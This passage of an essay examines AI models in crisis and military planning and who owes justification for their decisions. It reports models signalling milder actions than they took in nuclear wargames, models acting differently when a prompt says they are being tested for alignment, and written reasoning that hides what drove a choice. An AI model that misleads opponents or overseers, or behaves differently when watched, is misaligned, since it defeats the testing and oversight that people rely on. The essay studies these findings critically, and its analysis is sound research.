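Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and the highest level it reached was typically about 175, which is nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically reached 900. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, and a dozen games is a small sample. Still, anyone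 who had approved GPT-5.2 after watching only the first four games would have badly misjudged how it would play in the other eight.

Because Payne recorded signals and actions separately, one can check whether the models did what they announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so 72–75% of the time and Gemini 50%. Claude's figures varied greatly with how aggressive its action was:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
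|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as Claude cunningly building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. That may be right, but sorting the turns by action produces some of the pattern automatically, because an action near the top of the scale leaves little room for a more aggressive signal.

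The quoted reasoning doesn't show that Claude planned to mislead, even where its signal was misleading. In one game, Claude signalled nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850), explaining that "our territorial and conventional military position is catastrophic". This is a reason for drastic action, but it doesn't explain why Claude signalled something milder. The game required models to explain any gap between their forecast and their action, but not between their signal and their action.

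A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the outcome can also come from the simulation, which included accidents that occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. In one of these games, it announced and chose a campaign of tactical strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident changed this to all-out nuclear war (1,000). An investigator who saw only the reasoning and the outcome would wrongly conclude that the model had lied. Judging an AI's reasons after a failure therefore requires separate records of what it wrote, what it chose and what happened.

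Other passages contain a correct warning that had no visible effect on the decision. Claude once wrote, "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn escalated to 850. A reviewer who only checked whether the reasoning mentioned the main risk would have approved it.

Some of the stated reasons came straight from the prompt. Claude more than once justified pressing its attack by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". If a real system gave such a reason, whoever wrote that sentence into its instructions would be the person to question.

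### The same question five times

Each of these games follows one path, so it can't show whether a model would have chosen differently on another run. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight models each prompt five times, with the answer options shuffled each time. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. The models gave about 380,000 answers in total.

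On the escalation prompts, models gave the same answer in all five runs in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. In those cases, a government that asked once and acted on the answer would have left that choice partly to chance.

Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. A lower temperature would probably make the answers more repeatable, but it would not make them better. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though only in 1.9% of its answers.

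Inconsistency can be reasonable, because some crises are close calls on which two competent officers might disagree. A staff that ran a model five times and got three different answers would learn that the decision needed more thought. But an AI that plans alone acts on one run, so nobody sees what it might have chosen on the others.

Each run of a model can produce its own reasons, which makes its decision harder to justify. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, a 2026 study, examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed, although GPT-4o was an exception. The questions were not about crises, but if much the same reasoning can lead to either a blockade or a negotiation, it does little to justify choosing one over the other.

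The models' choices also depended on which country was deciding. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap could reflect prejudice or real differences in doctrine. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell from their design which differences are appropriate.

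Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's escalation answers but occurred in 95% of Payne's games. The second figure is a share of whole games, each with many chances to use a weapon, so the two aren't directly comparable. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, and they could lose. A model that looks restrained when it answers single questions may therefore behave quite differently over a long crisis.

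### One sentence about testing

How an organisation tests a model can also change the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high. The models scored their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the process with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

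The extra sentence lowered the average score from about 21 to 7. All 20 models became less willing to go to war, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from about 27 to almost zero.

The models gave only a number and no reasons, so Chupilkin worked out from the scores how much each fact had counted. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when the sentence was added, civilian victims mattered most for 12. The evidence that the sentence made the models give more weight to civilian victims is weak, because the average weight hardly changed after adjusting for the narrower spread of scores. The order changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support.

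If an authorising body's test is obvious, the body may approve one way of weighing the facts and then get another in use. The sentence may have revealed a test, acted as an instruction to apply "human values", or both. Chupilkin did not separate the two effects. In either case, the body should test the system with prompts that look like the ones it will receive in real use.

### Does the written reasoning produce the choice?

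A model's stated reasoning explains its choice only if it helped produce that choice. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that reasoning is faithful when the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps rather than by a shortcut around them. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the steps, the steps must not leave out any critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. These conditions don't require a model to report every internal calculation.

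They then collect cases where a model's stated reasons don't explain its answer. In one set of experiments, researchers planted a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4 worked backwards from 4 and invented arithmetic that seemed to lead there. Planning documents can easily contain such hints. If an order mentions in passing that the minister favours the coastal route, a model might choose that route and give a page of reasons that don't mention the minister.

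Those were older models, and Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used no hints. It asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In the public policy version, each option had a rating of low, medium or high for effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation.

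To find out what actually drove the choices, they fitted a statistical model to thousands of earlier decisions. It has the form

log-odds of choosing A = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*d*₄

where each *d* is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute, and each *b* is the weight that the earlier choices imply for it. The attribute with the largest product *bd* in favour of the predicted choice counts as the driver. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and ease a weight of 0.5. If plan A is one level safer and two levels easier than plan B, safety contributes 1.2 and ease contributes 1.0, so safety is the driver.

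The formula predicted 80% of new choices correctly. The attribute the language model named was the driver in 61% of cases overall and in 70% of the policy cases. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni found that removing the information about the driver changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the information about the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. So the named reason often had some influence, but usually less than the one the model left out.

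Some of these mismatches are harmless. In the example above, a model that named ease instead of safety would be only slightly wrong, and mismatches were much more common when the top two attributes were close. The language models were also fairly small. Still, a council that rejects a plan because it disagrees with the stated reason may be objecting to a factor that wasn't the main one behind the plan.

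In strategic games, a model's move can contradict its stated reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes models that wrote plausible strategy and then made a move that didn't fit it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined models' internals and found that they often held accurate information about the hidden state of the game but made only weak use of it to choose good moves. The letter used to label an action could also affect the choice.

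### Evidence that the reasoning does some work

A model's written reasoning can affect its decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. A long planning problem may therefore produce more faithful reasoning than a quick choice between two options. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning is faithful, because a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

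In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises a nuclear-armed country that is already winning against an opponent without nuclear weapons, so a strike would be gratuitous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when the English prompt told it to reason in English, but in only 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese.

Claude also launched less often when its reasoning used moral words. In 30 English runs without any instruction about language, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral words and 11 of the 17 without them. Touchent cautions that this pattern can't establish cause, since the model produces the reasoning and the decision together. The two-language experiment is stronger evidence, although the language instruction may have affected more than the written text. The finding is also far from general, since five of the nine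 models launched in most runs whatever the language.

If the reasoning does affect the choice, the language the model reasons in may affect it too, and nobody could justify a nuclear strike to its victims or anyone else by saying that the adviser had reasoned in English.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Claude launched in 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about how to reason, and in 93% when it was told to write all its analysis in English. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a milder effect in choices between gambles. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models choose more rationally, but asking for a full mathematical one often undid part of the improvement. If an organisation tests a system without asking for reasons and then asks for them in use, the system may decide somewhat differently than it did in testing.

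### Checking reasons by changing the facts

A more reliable way to find out what a choice depended on is to change one fact and ask again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this. In one example, a model misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. The original names had misled it, even though they didn't affect what the code did.

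Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. The experiments with changed prompts cost only about one or two dollars per investigation.

A county could use the same method. Suppose an AI ranks an evacuation route first and gives the care home on that route as its reason. The emergency director could delete the care home from the data and run the ranking thirty more times. If the route still came first every time, its ranking didn't depend on the care home. Students at the US Army's staff college did something similar when they reran a battle with weaker artillery support. The method shows what the output depends on, but someone still has to decide whether it should depend on that.

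### A good argument with the wrong history

An emergency director can check the reason a model states for its choice. If the reason holds up, she can adopt it as her own, even when a planted hint led the model to that choice.

A model's track record matters when a reader has to take part of its argument on trust. In a crisis, that part is often the most important, because it concerns what the opponent will do. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory with one turn left after the current one. It reasoned that because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's inference looked reasonable, and a reader could not have found the mistake by rereading it. The reader would have needed to know how often Claude's inferences of this kind were right.

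How a system reached one decision also matters for predicting its next one. A person who believes that a system spared a city for moral reasons will expect it to spare the next one. If the cause was a sentence about testing or the language of the prompt, that expectation is unfounded.

When an AI plans alone, nobody checks its argument before it moves, not even the parts a person could easily check. People can use its written reasons in an inquiry afterward, but by then it is too late to stop a bad plan.

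### Commanders rationalise too

One could reply that all this is true of people too. Commanders often decide first and find their reasons later, and they are not always honest about those reasons, even with themselves. Payne compares GPT-5.2's tendency to expect restraint from its opponents to the wishful thinking of leaders before the First World War. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their 43% doesn't show that models are less consistent than officers.

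The reply is right that justifying a decision has never required pure motives. A general who orders a retreat out of fear may still be right to retreat, and can defend the order by pointing out that ammunition is low. No staff has ever had pure motives, so it would be unfair to demand them from a machine.

But a commander also commits herself when she gives her reasons. If she says she crossed the river because the bridge was intact, her colleagues will expect her not to cross when the next bridge is down, or to explain why she did. A model that starts its next run without a record of the last one has no such commitment. Someone would have to build the system to keep that record and apply it. Even then, it is an open question whether an AI could owe anyone its reasons.

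People also have long experience of what distorts human reasons. A council knows to be careful when an official recommends a friend for a contract, but it has no similar instinct for how the language of a prompt or the label on an option might sway a model's recommendation. Such a quirk can also affect more decisions than one officer's vanity, because many headquarters may use the same model.

An officer who has already made a decision can ask a model to write up the reasons, which makes rationalising easier. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that producing a plausible rationale for a human decision is a much weaker achievement than identifying what led to it.

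Models are easier to test than generals in one respect: researchers can put a model through the same crisis thirty times, changing one fact at a time, to find out what drives its decisions. Since this is easy to do, a body that authorises a model to plan alone has little excuse for not doing it first.

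## Can an AI owe a justification, or only people and institutions?

An AI system can give reasons for an evacuation plan, but that doesn't mean it owes them to anyone. If it did, residents would be entitled to demand reasons from the system, and it would wrong them by giving none. Few people think of software this way. But if the software chose the evacuation route and can't owe anyone a justification, it is unclear who does, because the people working with it didn't choose the route.

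### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual way of dealing with machines. The operating manual specifies what a machine will do. If the machine does that, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
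2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. For some of what these machines do, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and such a lift has to make mistakes to learn. Matthias adds that a human checker often doesn't solve the problem, because the machine may be too fast to supervise or may have information that the checker lacks.

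Suppose the county's planning system adjusts its routes after every drill and then, in a real flood, sends the buses down a flooded street. If nobody could have foreseen this, Matthias gives a good reason not to blame the engineers or the emergency director for that route. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn this way, but it can answer the same question differently on different runs, so much of the unpredictability remains.

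But the county did control whether to use the system. Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings. He thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, which may be true of a tower with 16 lifts but is less convincing for a county with human planners and weeks to prepare. The control premise also fits blame better than answerability, since it is fair to ask the director why she let the system choose the streets even if she couldn't foresee the turn.

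In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. In his view, an army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander did not control the choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because no one can justly be held responsible.

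Sparrow bases his case partly on what an army owes the relatives of dead soldiers, who "are entitled to an answer as to why they died". They should learn who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow also sees a version of the problem when a human makes the final decision but relies on an AI's information, like a pilot who fires at an aircraft that software has marked as hostile. A commander who adopts an AI's plan is in much the same position.

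Most of the argument, however, is about punishment. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, a 2024 paper, points out that writers on the gap mean different things by responsibility, and that Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment. Suppose an AI plans an air campaign on its own and chooses to destroy a bridge with civilians on it. Punishing the commander for that choice may be unfair, but she can still tell the relatives why she relied on the system and what limits she set. If Sparrow is right that using such a system is wrong, whoever decided to use it may deserve blame for that decision.

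The relatives still wouldn't know why the system chose that bridge. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does, in exchange for the prestige of an office. This would give the relatives someone to hold responsible, but a general who signed such an agreement would know no more about the choice of bridge than before.

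### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leaves too many responsible people, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability, and he proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this strict answerability. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he caused the death, and every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. The parents may therefore ask him to answer for it.

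To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason to do something persists even after someone fails to do it. A parent who doesn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can't undo the accident, but he can do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family. To avoid that, he has to acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

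Kiener presents this as the best explanation of the case but admits that the argument isn't conclusive. Some philosophers reject it. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Strict answerability is milder than strict liability in law, because proof that the driver took care would clear him of blame. Under strict liability, that proof would make no difference.

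In the bridge accident, the contractor supplied an outdated weight limit, the supplier built the ranking method and the director approved the plan. If each was obliged to guard against sending people over an unsafe bridge, each is answerable, and none can use the others as an excuse. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer or make it sensible to ask someone else first, but it doesn't remove the duty. If the county had a backup system that would have chosen the same bridge, the backup's supplier would not be answerable, because the backup played no part in the accident.

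In Kiener's view, questioning everyone is impractical, but singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can take responsibility voluntarily, which permits others to hold that person answerable. The dilemma is probably milder in planning than in a car accident, because planning organisations have already given someone the authority to reject the plan. The passengers therefore have a good reason to question the director first.

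The second condition is doubtful for people far from the plan. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. It isn't obvious that this obligation makes a company that trains a general-purpose language model responsible for guarding against overloaded bridges in one county. The account also covers only harm, so it can't explain why the director owes the council her reasons a week before the rain. That duty comes from her role as director, and it is compatible with Kiener's view.

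A larger problem is that the answerable people may be unable to explain the decision. The lorry driver may need only to say that he did his best and failed, but the passengers want to know why their bus was on that bridge. If an AI chose the route alone, fifty people could each give an honest account of their own part without any of them knowing the reason for the route.

### Values that come with the tool

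Even when a person makes the final decision, some of the judgements in it may not be hers. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) separates the questions of who is to blame for a decision, who can justify it, and whose decision it was. A decision is a person's own to the extent that it reflects her value judgements. An attributability gap arises when values built into a tool significantly influence the outcome but the user has never endorsed them.

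Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who values diversity, team spirit and specialist skills. She uses a system that ranks applicants, but she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, the choice is less hers than if she had read the applications herself, even if the system makes no factual mistake. It is not enough that she happens to share the system's values, because she would need to know what they are.

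A planning tool can make a trade-off that no person has considered. Suppose the county's system treats a one-hour delay for a thousand residents as worse than a small extra risk for forty people in a care home. The emergency director approves the resulting plan without knowing this. She never weighed the delay against the risk herself, and perhaps nobody at the software company did either.

The director could examine the weights and endorse them, or the supplier could let her set them. Zeiser also considers using AI only to describe the situation and leaving the recommendation to people. This helps, but descriptions contain value judgements too. If the system marks a road as closed when the chance of flooding reaches 10%, the map will show fewer usable routes than if the threshold were 30%. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much danger is acceptable before the planners compare any routes.

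All advisers bring values with them, and Zeiser accepts that relying on other people's judgements is practically unavoidable. A director who relies on a human hydrologist also takes on some of the hydrologist's caution. She can ask the hydrologist about it, but many of the choices made in building a machine-learning system are intuitive and nobody wrote them down.

People can defend choices they did not make, so Zeiser's argument doesn't show that nobody can justify the plan. A new minister can study a predecessor's railway and give good reasons for continuing it. The director can likewise examine the trade-off between the residents and the care home and decide that she agrees with it. Until she does, her approval is weak evidence that anyone has judged the trade-off acceptable.

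### Supplying reasons without owing them

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) describes responsibility as a practice in which people justify their actions to those affected, with reasons that those affected can understand. She reports that most philosophers in the field think AI systems cannot be responsible, because they lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality (roughly, having thoughts about thoughts). If that is right, an AI system can't owe anyone a justification.

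An AI system can still supply reasons that help justify a decision. A tide table can give a harbour master an excellent reason to delay a ship, but the harbour master owes the crew the explanation. An AI system can offer far more than a tide table, including objections and comparisons between plans, but the person who uses its reasons still owes the justification. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) build on this division of labour. They want AI systems to give reasons for their recommendations so that the human who decides can bear responsibility for the decision.

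Buddeberg warns that if nobody understands how an AI reached its result, a human intermediary can no longer justify it and can at best explain why people used the system. This goes too far for plans that people can check independently. The director can defend the bridge route with facts she has checked herself, however the system arrived at it. The warning is stronger when the plan depends on a judgement that nobody can check in time.

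The claim that AI systems lack what responsibility requires is also open to dispute, and future systems may differ from present ones. *The decision no one authored*, a 2026 paper, separates the question of whether a machine has a mind from the question of which people must answer for what it does. This seems right for planning. Even if a future system could owe a justification of its own, the council that put it in charge would still have to explain that decision.

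### A robot that explains itself by its rules

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) sets AI researchers the more ambitious goal of building systems with "justified agency". Such a system follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. It must justify its activities as well as explain them, because its account has to rest on standards that other people accept.

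Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built a small system that does this. A simulated robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has two rules, written in a logic that can express "always" (G) and "eventually" (F):

- **No stealing:** G ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)). The robot must never leave the shop holding an object *o* that it hasn't bought.
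- **Bring everything:** F(leave ∧ holding(*o*)). The robot must eventually leave while holding each object *o*.

The robot counts the objects for which each rule fails. If it buys the glasses and leaves the watch, it breaks only the second rule, once. If it buys one item and steals the other, it breaks the first rule once and satisfies the second. The first rule, against stealing, has strict priority, so no number of missing items could justify a theft. The robot therefore buys one item and leaves.

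To answer a "why" question, the system looks for an alternative in which the robot acted differently and compares the rules broken in each case. When asked why the robot didn't leave with everything, it answers that the robot could have, but that this "would have broken more important rules". On request, it describes the theft this would have required. When asked why the robot bought the glasses, it answers that buying the watch would have been just as good. It also points out when a question rests on a false assumption or asks for something impossible.

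These answers have a clear advantage over a language model's written reasoning because they come from the same rules that determined the robot's choice, so they can't cite a rule that played no part in it. In a test with 89 people, readers found the explanations clearer than two simpler versions and felt they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than one that inserted raw logical formulas into its answers, but the difference in trust between it and a robot that gave only vague answers fell just short of statistical significance. The test measured readers' impressions of short transcripts, not whether the robot's rules were good.

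An evacuation planner built this way could have one rule against sending a bus over a bridge too weak to hold it and a lower-priority rule to evacuate everyone before the water arrives. It could tell residents which rule put their street last. This would be harder in a real flood, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that every action has a known result. They leave open what a reasonable explanation would be when a bad outcome is due to chance.

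The planner also couldn't defend the order of its rules. Suppose a bus is slightly over the bridge's weight limit and forty people will drown unless it crosses. Giving the bridge rule strict priority keeps the bus off the bridge. If the residents object that this is absurd, the system can repeat that the rule has priority, but only the people who set the priorities can explain or change them.

Kasenberg and colleagues' robot explains its choice in terms of norms, which makes it useful to the people who owe a justification, but it doesn't owe one itself. Many officials also apply rules they didn't write, and a clerk who refuses a late application may be unable to defend the deadline. But the clerk, unlike the robot, can recognise that a case is exceptional, take it to a superior or refuse to apply a cruel rule, and others can reproach her if she doesn't.

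The law could still treat a machine as responsible. In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias proposed criteria for purely legal responsibility that avoid the question of whether machines have minds. Such responsibility might help the bus passengers get compensation, but it would not by itself explain why the system chose the bridge.

### Can the team itself owe the reasons?

Organisations already owe justifications that no single member could give. A council can explain and defend a decision after every councillor who voted for it has left. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organised to form judgements and goals and act on them. They consider such a group responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

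Part of their case is that a group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a planning team consists of a hydrologist, a transport planner and an AI system whose view counts as a vote. All three agree that the buses should use the old bridge only if both the water will cut off the longer road and the bridge can carry a bus.

| Member | Will the water cut the longer road? | Can the bridge carry a bus? | Use the bridge? |
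|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | Yes | No | No |
| Transport planner | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team will use the bridge if it votes on the two questions and accepts the conclusion that follows from its answers, but not if it votes directly on the bridge. In the second case, its decision will contradict its stated views. A team that wants consistent reasons may therefore have to adopt a plan that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this kind of result as evidence that a group's judgement is more than the sum of its members' judgements.

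In this hybrid team, though, only the AI accepts the whole argument for the bridge. When the residents ask for the team's reasons, the two people can recite them, but neither believes all of them. An all-human team could also have only one member who accepts the whole argument, but that person could defend it as her own.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. His view is more open to machines being answerable than the majority view is, but a system that merely produces fluent reasons would not meet his demanding standard.

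Some hybrid teams come closer to being group agents than others. A permanent military staff has procedures, records and a lasting role, so it might qualify whether or not one of its members is an AI. A planner and a chatbot working together for one afternoon do not form a group that anyone could question a year later. Most planning teams only recommend a plan, and someone else adopts it. The county or the army is a better candidate than the team because it lasts longer and controls the decision.

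List and Pettit don't intend group responsibility to excuse individuals, since members can also be responsible for their own parts. Buddeberg, drawing on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, describes how people can share responsibility without treating the team as an agent. On this view, people who can exchange reasons are jointly responsible for finding problems and making sure someone deals with them. The hydrologist and the transport planner would therefore share a duty to see that somebody checks the bridge's weight limit. The AI might help them notice the problem, but it would not share the duty.

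### Decisions that need a person

So far, the concern has been whether anyone can give the reasons for a plan. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something can be missing even when an AI makes the correct decision and everyone knows why:

1. Every person is owed recognition respect, which is the respect due to someone simply as a human being and moral agent.
2. When a decision deeply affects someone's life, liberty or health, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse it for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for them.
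3. An AI system can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and the vulnerability that people share.
4. People therefore have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

Susienka describes the moral agent's role as bearing the moral weight. A judge who reads out a sentence produced by software does not bear that weight, even if she would have chosen the same sentence herself. Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they lose practice in taking responsibility for their society. Adding a human who can override the system may not be enough, because people under pressure to accept its output will rarely override it.

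The argument is about judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people they decide about. Susienka treats autonomous weapons and self-driving cars separately, partly because they often leave people too little time to take control. The argument therefore doesn't directly apply to a commander in battle or a director whose county is already flooding. It applies better to a council deciding months in advance which streets to evacuate last.

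Most planning differs from sentencing. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case", and objects to decisions that treat people as statistics. But human planners also rely on statistics, because nobody can plan a county's evacuation by considering each resident individually. Her argument is strongest for the parts of a plan that single someone out. If one care home resident can't survive the journey and the plan leaves her behind, somebody should have considered her case and be willing to explain the decision to her family.

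The best reply to Susienka appeals to the people who would die because a human made the decision. Suppose the AI's plan would leave two people to drown, while the best human plan would leave five. Before the flood, when nobody knows who will be in danger, every resident has a good reason to prefer the AI's plan. Insisting on the human plan would sacrifice three more people so that a person could decide, and it is hard to see how that respects them.

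Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall and that some people may prefer it, for instance because human officials have treated them unfairly. She would still count the missing human judgement as a loss. The county can often avoid choosing between the AI's plan and human judgement, because people can study the plan before the flood and adopt it as their own if they agree with it. This takes time, so the right to a human decision is easiest to defend when people plan well in advance and hardest when a delay would cause deaths.

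### When the AI plans alone

Suppose the river rises faster than forecast one night. While the emergency director is asleep, the county's system redraws the evacuation routes and sends out the orders, as the county had authorised it to do. It leaves Mill Street until last, and two residents drown.

Matthias would say that the families can't fairly blame anyone for the order of the streets if nobody could have predicted it. Sparrow, who wrote about war, thinks no army should use a system that makes comparable choices with nobody responsible for them. Under both arguments, the families can still blame the county if it was careless in approving the system.

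On Kiener's view, the supplier, the testers and the officials who authorised the system may all have to answer to the families, even if they took every reasonable precaution. List and Pettit would add the county itself, which can still owe an answer after those officials have left. A system like the one Kasenberg and colleagues built could report which rule put Mill Street last, but the people who chose the rule would have to defend it.

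Zeiser's account concerns tools that support a human decision, but no person made this one. The county would come closest to owning the decision if it had examined and endorsed the system's priorities beforehand. Susienka's complaint about a missing human judgement is weaker against a decision made in minutes at night than against the county, if it also left those priorities to the system when it had months to discuss them.

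None of this means that a present-day AI system owes the families an answer. The county owes them its reasons for letting the system plan alone, and it can prepare those before any flood. But the county may be unable to explain why Mill Street came last. Its officials might find a good reason afterwards, but the families could still object that no person had considered their street while there was time to change the order.

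## What must a person know before adopting a plan that an AI proposed?

If the emergency director had been awake on the night of the flood, she could have read the new routes and rejected them. It is less clear whether she should have, because an AI's plan can look wrong even when it is better than anything a person would have thought of.

Military planners face the same problem. Suppose a commander has to capture a bridge on the far side of a town. She would normally send infantry through the town first, because enemy soldiers hiding in buildings can destroy tanks at close range. Her AI system recommends sending the tanks straight through. She would reject this plan from a junior officer, but the system has done well in exercises, and its plan may account for something she has missed.

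### Move 37

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson starts from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked the commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played it at one in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad, but later said that it made all the earlier stones work together. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

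Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI planning systems to have it too. AlphaGo had played against itself far more often than any person could play. It also cared only about winning, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a big one. From this, Simpson builds an argument about command:

1. Much of the advantage of an AI planner will come from recommendations that people would not have thought of and are inclined to reject.
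2. Accepted military principles count against such a recommendation, so the commander can't use them to judge it. All she has to go on is how reliable the system is in general.
3. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the institutions that develop, buy and approve the system.
4. As long as she uses the system as directed, responsibility for the result rests mainly with the authorising body, and so does any blame.
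5. A commander must achieve her objective while minimising the risk to her own people and to civilians. If her military knows that the system's plans do this better, she has a duty to follow them.

Simpson extends the fourth step to unsurprising recommendations. The commander would also lose her claim to praise, since a victory would no longer show much about her.

Giving final approval isn't enough to make a person to blame for a mistake. Simpson illustrates this with an imaginary ship's gun that shoots down 1,000 drones in five seconds, but only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot without being able to judge any of them, so it would be unfair to blame her for a mistake. But she mainly lacks time, and a commander planning next month's campaign has much more of it.

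### What the commander can check

A system's overall reliability can be a poor guide to whether its surprising recommendations are right. Suppose the army has tested the system in 100 exercises and asked experienced commanders what they would have done in each.

| Commanders' view of the recommendation | Recommendations | Turned out sound | Share sound |
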